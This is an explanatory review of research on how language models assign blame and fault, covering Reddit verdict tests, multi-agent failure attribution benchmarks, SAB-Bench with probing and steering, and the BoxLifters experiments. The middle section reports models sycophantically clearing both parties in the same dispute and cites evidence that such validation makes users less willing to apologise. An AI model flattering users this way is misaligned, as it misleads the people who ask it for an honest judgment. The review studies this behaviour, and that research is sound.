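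The order of speaking clearly had a large effect, so this isn't clear evidence of which model persuades which. The labels also leave little room for compromise. If one model put the narrator's share of the blame at 80 percent and the other at 40, they could meet at 60, but with labels at least one of them has to switch category to reach agreement. Two models that settle on ESH may still disagree about whether the narrator deserves half of the blame or nearly all of it.

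Researchers can get more detailed results from the same format by measuring the probability a model assigns to each label. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this for 250 Reddit posts after showing models a short, irrelevant story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Unpleasant stories usually had the largest effects, with average shifts of up to 28 percentage points in a label's probability. The direction of the shift varied by model.

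The probability that a model gives a verdict doesn't measure the share of fault it assigns, though. A model that answers YTA 60 percent of the time may be alternating between blaming the narrator entirely and not at all, which would make it unstable. Another model may consistently treat the narrator as 60 percent at fault and answer YTA every time.

Human commenters express a similar gradation. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 posts and sorted them into two sides, YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH. For each post, they measured how evenly commenters were divided and what proportion of the comments on each side sounded certain. The majority was usually more certain when the minority was smaller than about 30 percent, but either side could be more certain when opinion was close to evenly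 divided.

They then asked 2,159 people to judge two of the disputes each and report their confidence, and to do both again after some of them had seen information about other people's verdicts. In a control group that saw none of this information, 5.3 percent of judgments weakened, meaning the person changed sides or became less confident. Among people who saw how divided the commenters were, 15.9 percent of judgments weakened. Some people became more confident without changing sides, which would not have shown up in a record of verdicts alone.

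Even so, neither certainty nor a divided vote measures how much someone is at fault. A person can be certain that driver B, who double-parked the van, deserves only 10 percent of the blame. And if 80 percent of commenters think a narrator was wrong, they may all think the wrong was minor. Merging YTA with ESH makes the problem worse, because a vote that blames only the narrator then counts the same as one that blames everybody.

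### Asking once from each side

The narrator of a Reddit dispute is also the person asking for a judgment, so a model may side with them out of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models' verdicts with the forum's and found that, on average, the models cleared 42 percent of the narrators whom the forum had found at fault.

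That result may simply mean that the models have more lenient standards than Reddit users. To rule this out, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, used GPT-4o to retell 1,591 posts from the other party's point of view. The forum had cleared the narrator in all of the original posts. Models judged both versions of each conflict and could answer only YTA or NTA. Whatever its standards, a model should not side with each party against the other.

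On average, the eleven models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for the small model Llama-3-8B. Clearing users of blame can also affect how they behave. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng et al. found that people became less willing to take responsibility and apologise after a model validated their actions.

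Newer models still clear both sides, at rates that differ between the chat website and the API, the connection that software developers use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of these pairs to four recent models through both. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks about the same evening, and the verdict was NTA both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of pairs through the API but in 43.0 percent on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. A researcher who tests only the API could therefore be badly wrong about what ordinary users experience.

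The check has its own weaknesses. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short student project by Wang, found that 52 percent of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but the effect was still substantial. The check also allows only YTA and NTA as answers, so a model that finds nobody at fault can't answer NAH. It has to answer NTA for both versions and is counted as sycophantic.

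A version of the check that asks for percentages would show how much fault the model leaves unassigned. Suppose the model tells each of the two narrators in a dispute, "you bear 30 percent". Each answer implies that the other party bears 70 percent, but the two shares add up to only 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent of the fault unassigned. In the table, a model limited to one-word answers is assumed to clear any narrator whose share is below 50 percent.

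| Share given to A when A asks | Share given to B when B asks | One-word verdicts | Fault missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30 percent | Both cleared | 40 points |
| 49 percent | 49 percent | Both cleared | 2 points |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | Both cleared | 90 points |
| 60 percent | 0 percent | A blamed, B cleared | 40 points |

The one-word check fails the first three rows alike, although the second is almost perfectly consistent and the third is absurd. It passes the last row, even though as much fault disappears there as in the first.

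Some fault may be missing because people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out their worst moments. In the dinner example, the child describes drinks at a sports bar, while the mother describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A judge who believed each account in turn might reasonably give the narrator 30 percent both times. A cleaner test would state identical facts in both versions and change only which party is "I". Any fault still missing would then be due to who was asking.

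### One culprit for a failed team

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and developers often have several agents work on a task together. When the team fails, someone has to find out why. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test of whether models can do this. It contains logs of what the agents did in 184 failures from 127 teams. For each failure, the model has to name the one agent and the one step responsible.

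Three human experts wrote the answer key. They looked for a "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the later steps were adjusted to fit. If a log contained several such errors, the earliest became the answer.

The researchers mainly tested GPT-4o, presenting the log in different ways. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time. Finding the right step was much harder, and the best method, reading the log one step at a time, succeeded 14.2 percent of the time. On the shorter logs, which came from automatically assembled teams, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing would have (19 percent).

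Scores have since improved. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues had the model first mark a handful of suspicious steps, then choose the faulty step from the whole log with those in mind. GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the step rose to 33 percent on the shorter logs and 28 percent on the longer ones, and it named the right agent in 63 to 68 percent of cases. But accuracy on the shorter logs still reached 32 percent when the researchers marked steps at random, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on marking the right steps.

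Better models help as well. In *CatchBench* (2026), which followed Who&When's procedure of showing the whole log at once, GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45 percent of failures. The later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in about half. Among smaller models, the larger one isn't always better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the shorter logs than one a third of its size.

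These tests are difficult partly because models often receive incomplete records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing tests usually show what each agent wrote but not the inputs it was working from. Supplying the full record improved accuracy by up to 76.5 percent. It is hard to judge whether an agent was careless without knowing what information it had, just as a jury would struggle to assess driver A without knowing whether the van blocked A's view.

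If decisive errors tend to occur at similar points in the log, a method can also score well by guessing from position, without understanding what went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the correct step as the main confound, and therefore reports how far a method improves on such guesses.

### When several agents could have prevented it

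Suppose a team of three agents has to report a company's sales growth. The researcher copies a figure from the wrong year. The analyst calculates the growth correctly from that figure. The checker, whose only job is to compare the numbers with the source, approves the report without opening the source.

Either the researcher or the checker could have prevented the failure, so both made a decisive error. Under Who&When's rule, the correct answer is the researcher, because its error came first. A model that names the checker gets no credit for identifying the agent, and neither does a model that names the analyst, who did nothing wrong. A person dividing the fault might put 55 percent on the researcher, 45 percent on the checker and nothing on the analyst. By that division, naming the checker is only slightly wrong, while naming the analyst is a serious mistake.

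One practical reason to prefer the earliest error is that the agent that exposes a problem often did not create it, which is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error. But the order of events is a poor guide to fault. The checker resembles a driver who had ample time to avoid a careless victim, and even the rule of contributory negligence does not protect that driver from liability. A decisive error is also defined by what would have happened without it, so the definition captures causal contribution but not how careless the agent was.

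Zhang and colleagues report that in many Who&When logs, several agents had made mistakes. The three experts who wrote the answer key had to choose the most serious one, and their choice was sometimes subjective. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and the finished key lists one agent for each failure without recording their doubts.

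In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreement among their experts. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. They differed in up to about 60 percent of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The researchers ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them.

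When models answered several times, their answers matched the experts' views well. From this, In and colleagues conclude that the poor scores on Who&When came largely from the benchmark accepting only one right answer. That is probably true in part, but a model that answers several times also has more chances to be right when the key accepts several steps. The ranking also reflects how many experts marked a step, not how much fault they assigned to it. A step marked by two of the three experts has 67 percent support, but all three might agree that it was a minor mistake.

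Other researchers have loosened the format. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets a model name several responsible agents, but tells it to leave out any agent that only followed another's faulty instructions. Under those rules, a model would leave out the analyst and name both the researcher and the checker, but would not say which was more to blame. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adapts the Who&When method so that the model scores every action by its contribution to the outcome, which comes closer to a graded judgment. *DCFA* (2026) allows for failures that several errors cause jointly and that no single correction would prevent, but it still selects only the error whose correction would help most.

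*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from many actions that were each reasonable. In such cases, only the agents as a group can be responsible. A test that requires one name forces the model to blame an agent that did nothing unreasonable. Asking the model to assign each agent a share of the fault would not solve this unless it could also answer that none of them was at fault.

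### Where one verdict is enough

Reddit users supply single verdicts for free, in greater numbers than researchers could afford to commission. By comparison, the Who&When experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, even though they had to name only one agent and one step for each. Dividing the fault among all the agents would surely have taken them longer.

Tests that ask for one verdict are also easy to score. Klem and Peters collected about 19,000 pairs of one-word answers and discarded only 16 for lacking a valid verdict. For their open-ended questions, they needed a second model to grade the responses and human annotators to check the grading.

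People also find it easier to agree on simple labels. When two people sorted 100 of the free-form answers in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment into the five categories, they agreed on 66 percent. When they only had to decide whether the answer put any blame on the narrator, they agreed on 89 percent. This is a difficulty for graded tests, since finer categories give people more opportunities to disagree. It is also a reason to ask a simple question when that is enough, for example when a developer only needs to know which agent to repair first.

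A large enough set of single verdicts can even provide a kind of gradation. In the long Who&When logs, all the methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often, even though they misjudged many individual failures. If one agent is the culprit in 60 of 100 failures, its developer has a good idea where to start, but still doesn't know how much of the fault the agent bore in any one failure.

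## Rating each party separately: a benchmark of responsibility and blame

A model can rate everyone involved in a harm instead of naming one culprit. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAB-Bench, a test that works this way. The model rates how responsible a person in a story is for the harm and how much blame they deserve, choosing "no", "low", "medium" or "high" for each.

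In one story, a general running an artillery exercise orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings, A and B, and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader and the soldier both know, but the platoon leader still orders a strike on A, which injures the workers.

A single verdict would probably name the platoon leader. The other two are harder to judge because each has an excuse, since the general did not know and the soldier was following orders. The same person can also deserve different ratings for responsibility and blame. Yu and colleagues define responsibility as being accountable for an event, and blame as deserving moral criticism for it after allowing for justifications and excuses. Someone could reasonably give the general medium responsibility for commanding the exercise but little or no blame.

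### From harm to blame

SAB-Bench draws on attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events and decide who should answer for them. In Bernard Weiner's account of responsibility, an observer first asks whether a person or the situation caused the outcome. If a person did, the observer asks whether that person could control the cause, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances. Kelly Shaver's account of blame starts with the same distinction between human and impersonal causes, then asks whether the person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely, and whether they have a justification or an excuse.

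Coercion can move responsibility from one person to another. *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) gives the example of a captain who orders two riflemen to shoot a prisoner. The captain takes on the riflemen's responsibility to the extent that the order limits their freedom to refuse. Mao later helped build SAB-Bench.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out a more detailed sequence, the Path Model of Blame. An observer notices that something has violated a norm and works out whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. Otherwise, the observer decides whether the person or group acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer considers the person's reasons, and a good one, such as self-defence, leaves little blame. For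 an unintentional act, the observer considers whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so, meaning they could both foresee it and stop it.

Negligence cases usually follow the unintentional path. Driver B double-parked the van but did not mean to hurt anyone, so B's blame depends on whether drivers have a duty to keep the view of the road clear and whether B could have parked elsewhere.

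Malle and colleagues report experiments that support this order. People who heard about a harm and could ask for more information mostly asked who caused it. If they already knew that, they asked whether it was intentional, and if they knew it was, they asked why. In another experiment, people read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most take to describe an accident. They took longer to revise their judgment if they then learned Eric's reason for doing it than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. The reason implied that the act was intentional, so they had to revise their view that it was an accident before they could weigh the reason.

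The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks blame often comes before judgments of cause and intention. In his culpable control model, an immediate reaction to the person or the harm creates a desire to blame, which then distorts those judgments. He found that people thought a speeding driver did more to cause a crash if he was rushing to hide cocaine than if he was rushing to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have assumed the man with the cocaine was driving less carefully, which the study did not measure. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, discuss cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame.

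If Alicke is right, an answer key made of human judgments includes some of this distortion, and a model would need to reproduce it to get a perfect score. Mao and Gratch distinguish descriptive accounts of how people assign blame from normative accounts of how they should. SAB-Bench is descriptive, so a high score means a model agrees with people, whether or not they are right.

### Five facts about each person

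Yu and colleagues took five factors, or dimensions, from these theories and recorded which ones were present for each person they asked about. A natural reading of the artillery story gives the following values.

| Dimension | Meaning | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Performed the action deliberately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness | Acted free of orders, threats or pressure | Yes | Mostly | No |
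| Foreknowledge | Knew of the harm or should have foreseen it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability | Had the practical means to prevent it | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Obligation | Had a duty to prevent it | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Intention covers only the action, so all three people count as acting intentionally even if none of them wanted to injure the workers. Obligation means a duty to prevent the harm, so the soldier's duty to obey orders doesn't count. The platoon leader differs from the general mainly in foreknowledge and from the soldier mainly in voluntariness. If a model blames the general as much as the platoon leader, it may have given too little weight to what the general knew.

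The dimensions leave out causal contribution, which may matter a great deal in accidents. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010), people's ratings of each party's causal impact predicted blame, but their ratings of controllability and foreseeability did not. The paper covered only one case of negligence, but that case resembles the accident with the van more closely than the artillery strike does.

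Malle and colleagues would also object to the half of SAB-Bench's questions about responsibility. They left responsibility out of their own model because they consider the term "hopelessly equivocal". Researchers have used it to mean causing something, having a duty, intending an outcome and being to blame. Yu and colleagues gave their human raters guidance on what to consider, but the models' standard instructions contained no definition.

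### Writing the questions and the answer key

SAB-Bench has two parts. The first is a set of 472 invented stories, in which Yu and colleagues varied facts such as who knew what. In 320 of them, nobody has the kind of authority that would make them answerable for someone else's conduct. For example, a car hits a cyclist during a driving test. In 80, one person supervises another, such as a parent and child or a manager and intern. The other 72, including the artillery exercise, involve a chain of command. A model rates every person in these stories.

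The second part comes from 864 posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". GPT-5.4-mini rewrote them as short third-person stories without slang or identifying details, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the results. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that this kind of rewriting changes many of models' verdicts. That matters less here because the human raters also judged the rewritten stories. Models rate only one person in each of these stories.

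Every question exists in English and Chinese, which makes 8,800 in total. Two social psychologists rated them independently, without seeing the values of the five dimensions or knowing the research hypotheses. The two chose the same level for 86.8 percent of the questions. Yu and colleagues discarded the questions on which the raters differed, leaving 7,639.

The psychologists distinguished responsibility from blame. In the invented stories, they answered "no" to 8 percent of the remaining responsibility questions and 25 percent of the blame questions. Models can also answer related questions differently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models agreed closely with people about whether patients were responsible for their own harmful behaviour, but were much less willing than people to find a patient at fault for being deprived of a kidney.

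### Matching the level and matching the order

Yu and colleagues scored 32 models in two ways. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that exactly match the psychologists' level. Rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of the people within each invented story matches the psychologists' ordering, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. The two scores can differ sharply, as in this invented example.

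| | General | Platoon leader | Soldier | Exact matches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Low | High | Medium | | |
| Lenient model | No | Medium | Low | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Model that ignores ignorance | High | High | Medium | 2 of 3 | 0 |

The lenient model puts everyone in the correct order, although it matches no level exactly. The other model matches two levels but blames a general who knew nothing as much as the officer who knowingly endangered the workers, which is a worse error than the lenient model's when the task is to divide fault.

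Grok-4.3 had the best overall results, with 58.00 percent accuracy and a rank correlation of 0.627. Most models matched the level more often for responsibility but ranked people better for blame. Across all 32 models, accuracy averaged 43 percent for responsibility and 40 percent for blame, while rank correlation averaged 0.35 for responsibility and 0.40 for blame.

Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing a level of blame requires finer judgments about severity and excuses. The distribution of answers may also explain part of the difference. The psychologists used the four levels more evenly for blame, so always guessing the most common level scored about 31 percent for blame, compared with about 41 percent for responsibility. By both measures, the models improved on guessing more for blame than for responsibility.

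Some of the errors may arise because the models and the psychologists used the scale differently. The psychologists read definitions of each level and practised on a pilot set, whereas the models received only the names of the four levels. A model could give the facts the same weight as the psychologists did and still choose a different rating because it uses "medium" differently.

Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5 to 43.1 percent. Telling them to consider the five dimensions raised it to only 41.9 percent, and asking them to reconsider their first answer didn't help. Larger models generally did better, and among the 23 open models, size accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in accuracy. The models Yu and colleagues tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all lighter ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so these scores probably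 understate what the strongest models can do.

### Supervisors, orders and people with excuses

The overall scores don't show the large differences between kinds of story. When one person supervised another, always guessing the most common level of responsibility was right 60 percent of the time, and no language model tested did as well. GPT-5-mini came closest, at 52 percent. But on blame in the same kind of story, GPT-5-mini scored 67 percent, while always guessing the most common level scored 29 percent. Perhaps the word "responsible" caused the low scores on responsibility, since a manager is responsible for an intern in one sense even when the intern alone made the mistake.

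Models were also less accurate at ranking people by responsibility when authority was involved. The best rank correlation was 0.68 in stories without supervision or orders, 0.33 in stories with a supervisor, and 0.32 in stories with a chain of command.

GPT-5-mini was much less accurate about blame when people could not have foreseen the harm. Its accuracy was 36 percent for them, compared with 60 percent for people who knew of the harm or should have foreseen it. Grok-4.3 scored about 60 percent for both groups. The groups contain different stories and different mixes of correct answers, so foreknowledge alone may not explain GPT-5-mini's drop. But a model with this weakness could be unreliable in accident cases, where people often dispute what someone should have foreseen.

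### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A model can give the right level for the wrong reason, so Yu and colleagues also examined the internal computations of five small open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model wrote its answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the numbers to predict each dimension, such as whether the person being rated had an obligation to prevent the harm.

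For the invented stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven kinds of event, such as drownings and food allergies, and tested it on an eighth. In the three larger models, the probes for intention and obligation approached 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. In the larger models, the probes also mostly outperformed a classifier that used only the wording of the story, so they were detecting more than telltale phrases.

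Even so, a model may contain information that it doesn't use. To check, the researchers shifted the hidden state in the direction that a probe associated with more of a dimension, such as obligation, or in the opposite direction, and let the model write its answer. They expected ratings to rise when they strengthened a dimension and fall when they weakened it. For comparison, they made shifts of the same size in random directions and in directions learned from shuffled labels. A dimension passed if more than half of the answers moved as expected relative to each comparison.

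Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, when the researchers changed layers 60 or 80 percent of the way through the model. Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often. Changes made before the model began its reasoning sometimes affected the final answer too, though less consistently.

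These results are good evidence that the models represent facts relevant to blame, but weaker evidence that they use each one as a person would. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on 14 models. The researchers took the average difference between hidden states for acceptable and unacceptable versions of a statement and added it just before the answer. This raised the models' evaluation of both versions, for purely descriptive statements as well as moral ones. Similarly, adding the "obligation" direction in SAB-Bench might partly push the model towards answering "high" regardless of the facts. Random directions and shuffled labels can't rule this out, because we wouldn't expect either to favour higher ratings.

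### Contested cases and equal fault

Yu and colleagues discarded the questions on which the psychologists disagreed, which gave them a clear answer key but removed many of the cases where dividing blame is hardest. They dropped 9 percent of questions from stories without authority, 14 percent from those with a chain of command, 15 percent from those with a supervisor and 17 percent from the Reddit stories. If two raters had disagreed about the Scottish girl as much as the judges did, they would probably have dropped her case too. The scores therefore show how well models handle cases that two experts found fairly clear.

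Most of the psychologists' disagreements were probably small, because their agreement, corrected for chance, rises from about 0.83 to 0.94 on a version of the measure that penalises near misses less. Models get no partial credit for near misses in their accuracy scores, so when the key is "high", answering "medium" counts as wrong, just as answering "no" does.

Like the Reddit labels, the four levels also don't show shares of fault, because two drivers who both receive "high" may not deserve equal blame. Separate ratings need not add up to a fixed total. A rater can therefore judge two people fully responsible, but a court could not use the ratings to work out what each should pay.

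Equal fault may also cause a problem for the rankings. Always guessing the same level gives a rank correlation of exactly 0, presumably because it ranks nobody above anyone else. If the same rule applies when the psychologists give everyone in a story the same level, even a perfect answer would score 0. Models rate only one person in each Reddit story, so the rankings come entirely from invented cases. SAB-Bench therefore can't show whether a model blames the victim in a real quarrel nearly as much as the wrongdoer.

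The benchmark also doesn't record people's reasons for acting, which the Path Model treats as central to judging intentional acts. Models can give moral ratings similar to people's while attributing different motives, as Wu and Dreher (2026) found in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They gave five models a story from an earlier study of people's judgments, in which a doctor either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models broadly matched people's ranking of the doctor's moral character across the different choices. But all five rated the doctor's desire to help others higher when the doctor reported the fraud than when the doctor kept quiet, by up to 3.5 points on a six-point scale, while people's ratings of that motive hardly changed.

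## What models count when a team fails: the box-lifting experiments

A model can give much the same ratings as people while weighing different facts, as the story of the doctor and the fraudulent billing suggests. To find out which facts a model weighs, researchers need cases where different reasons lead to different answers. The 2025 paper *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, takes such cases from an invented game show called BoxLifters.

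In the game, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength from 1 to 10, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort, which is the percentage of that strength they use. Their force is their strength times their effort. The lift succeeds if the two forces add up to at least the weight of the box.

The researchers described 55 lifts to three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, giving all these numbers and the result each time. In separate questions, the models rated from 0 to 10 how much blame each contestant deserved for a loss or how much credit for a win. The researchers repeated each question with the contestants in the opposite order, for a total of 220 questions per model. The human ratings came from an earlier study, *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (2023).

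In every lift, the two contestants are matched in strength, effort or force, where force is strength times effort. If they are equally strong, the one who tries harder also exerts more force, so a judge who counts effort and a judge who counts force will both blame the other contestant. If they exert the same force, the stronger one must have tried less, so a judge who counts effort will blame the stronger one more, while a judge who counts only force will blame them equally. If they try equally hard, only the judge who counts effort will blame them equally.

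### Turning theories of blame into numbers

Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven formulas, which psychologists call cognitive models. Each expresses a theory of what the judge counts. The following four matter most for the results.

| Formula | Blame for a failure is proportional to | Credit for a success is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 − own force | Own force |
| Effort | 1 − own effort | Own effort |
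| Both-agent counterfactual | Average of *P*(own) and 1 − *P*(partner's) | The same |
| Ensemble | Average of the effort and both-agent formulas | The same |

*P* is the probability that a contestant could have changed the result alone. For a failure, it is the share of higher effort levels, in steps of one percentage point, at which the box would have been lifted. For a success, it is the share of lower levels, in the same steps, at which the lift would have failed. The both-agent formula therefore assigns a contestant more blame if they could easily have saved the lift, and less if their partner could have. The remaining formulas each use only one of strength, *P*(own) and *P*(partner's).

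In one of the study's failed lifts, both contestants have strength 5 and the box weighs 5. One contestant, here called Ann, makes a 20 percent effort and exerts a force of 1. The other, Ben, makes a 60 percent effort and exerts a force of 3, so their combined force of 4 is too small to lift the box.

The force formula gives Ann a blame score of 10 − 1 = 9 and Ben a score of 10 − 3 = 7, or 56 percent and 44 percent of the total.

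For the ensemble formula, Ann's lack of effort is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. With Ben's force unchanged, Ann needed a force of 2 to lift the box, an effort of at least 40 percent. Of the 80 levels above her actual effort, 61 would have been enough, so her *P* is 61 ÷ 80, or 0.7625. With Ann's force unchanged, Ben needed a force of 4, an effort of at least 80 percent. Of the 40 levels above his actual effort, 21 would have been enough, so his *P* is 21 ÷ 40, or 0.525.

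- Ann's both-agent score is (0.7625 + 0.475) ÷ 2 = 0.619, and Ben's is (0.525 + 0.2375) ÷ 2 = 0.381.
- Ann's ensemble score is (0.8 + 0.619) ÷ 2 = 0.709, and Ben's is (0.4 + 0.381) ÷ 2 = 0.391.
- Ann's share is 0.709 ÷ 1.100, or 64 percent, which leaves 36 percent for Ben.

The difference between 56 and 64 percent is small, and Ann gets more of the blame under both formulas. The theories differ in other ways on the two invented failures below, which match the contestants on effort and on force.

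| Equal quantity | Ann's strength, effort and force | Ben's strength, effort and force | Box | Force formula, Ann/Ben | Ensemble formula, Ann/Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (from the study) | 5, 20%, 1 | 5, 60%, 3 | 5 | 56/44 | 64/36 |
| Effort | 2, 50%, 1 | 6, 50%, 3 | 8 | 56/44 | 50/50 |
| Force | 4, 75%, 3 | 10, 30%, 3 | 8 | 50/50 | 20/80 |

In the last row, Ann could not have saved the lift even by trying her hardest, but Ben could have saved it with half his strength. The ensemble formula assigns Ben four fifths of the blame, while the force formula divides it equally because the two contributed equally.

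### GPT-4 and people on the same lifts

People's ratings followed the ensemble formula closely, with a correlation of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes, where 1 would be a perfect positive straight-line relationship. Force was the best overall fit for all three language models. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation with Force of 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes.

The lifts in which the contestants matched in effort, force or strength explain these numbers. When the contestants had tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, but the models generally gave more blame to the weaker one, who had exerted less force. When they had exerted the same force, the models blamed them about equally, while people put more blame on the stronger one, who had tried less. When they were equally strong, GPT-4, GPT-4o and people all put more blame on the one who had tried less.

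GPT-4 therefore agreed with people much more closely on some questions than on others.

| Model | Correlation with people, successes | Correlation with people, failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | -0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o-mini matched people's judgments of successful lifts as closely as GPT-4 did, but its blame ratings for failed lifts had almost no relation to people's. Testing only successful lifts would have made both models seem to judge teamwork much as people do.

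Saying that GPT-4 "used force" goes a little beyond the evidence. A correlation of 0.71 means the force formula explains about half of the variation in GPT-4's blame ratings, and it explains only about 12 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Force was the best of seven candidates, but psychologists had devised all seven to explain human judgments. They built the ensemble formula because the other six did not fit those judgments well enough, and it held up in a separate group of 99 people, so the human result is solid. Nobody made a comparable effort to find a formula that fits GPT-4's ratings.

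Correlations also don't show whether the shares are right. Suppose one judge gives Ann and Ben 9 and 7 points of blame, and another gives every contestant six points fewer, so Ann and Ben get 3 and 1. The two judges' ratings correlate perfectly, but the first judge's imply a 56 to 44 split and the second's imply 75 to 25. Even the 56 percent depends on the 10 in the force formula. Replacing that 10 with 5, Ann's and Ben's own maximum, would raise Ann's share to 67 percent. The experiment is good evidence about which facts affect a model's ratings, but not about the percentages the model would give.

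A further complication is that the recorded rating can be one the model would never give. To save money, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If a model would answer 5 with a probability of 40 percent and 10 with a probability of 60 percent, they recorded an 8.

### Asking for a bonus instead

In a second experiment, the same three models set the size of each contestant's bonus. The contestants had not known about the bonus, so they could not have tried harder to earn it. The human data came from *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues), whose bonus experiments had 360 participants.

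People based bonuses almost entirely on effort, with correlations of 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes. What a contestant could have done affected blame but apparently not bonuses. Unlike people, the models apparently based bonuses on the same factor as blame. Force remained the best fit, with correlations of 0.81 for failures and 0.95 for successes in GPT-4's case.

The wording affected how well the models agreed with people. For the same failed lifts, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.20 with people's when the question was about blame and 0.70 when it was about bonuses. Perhaps the models had trouble with blame because it goes down as a contestant's contribution goes up, while a bonus goes up with it. The follow-up to the study gives some support for this explanation.

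### Ten models from three companies

In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave the blame and credit questions to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force was the best overall fit for seven of them, including all four of Meta's Llama models. It tied with the ensemble formula for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, but neither explained that model's blame ratings well.

The two exceptions were GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B. For failures, their correlations with the force formula were negative (-0.38 and -0.78), meaning they tended to give more blame to the contestant who had lifted more. Their correlations for successes were 0.90 and 0.85, so they seem to have given a high number to whoever contributed most, whether the question was about credit or blame.

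Within each company's range, larger models generally agreed better with people about failures. Across the three Llama models, the correlation with the ensemble formula rose with size, from -0.29 to 0.25 to 0.38. The judgments of the largest, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), also correlated slightly less with force than those of the 70-billion-parameter version, at 0.62 against 0.73. That might be the start of a shift towards the human pattern, but three models are too few to establish one.

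*Actual or counterfactual?* suggests that the models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have become a success than how a success could have become a failure. The successful lifts may also have been an easier test, because a model could count the wrong thing and still give about the right amount of credit. GPT-4's credit ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the force formula, 0.80 with the both-agent formula and 0.79 with the ensemble, so these lifts hardly distinguish the theories. For GPT-4o, the both-agent formula did better than force, at 0.72 against 0.58. The claim that models count force therefore rests mainly on the failed lifts, which are also the ones that matter for dividing fault.

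### What newer tests add

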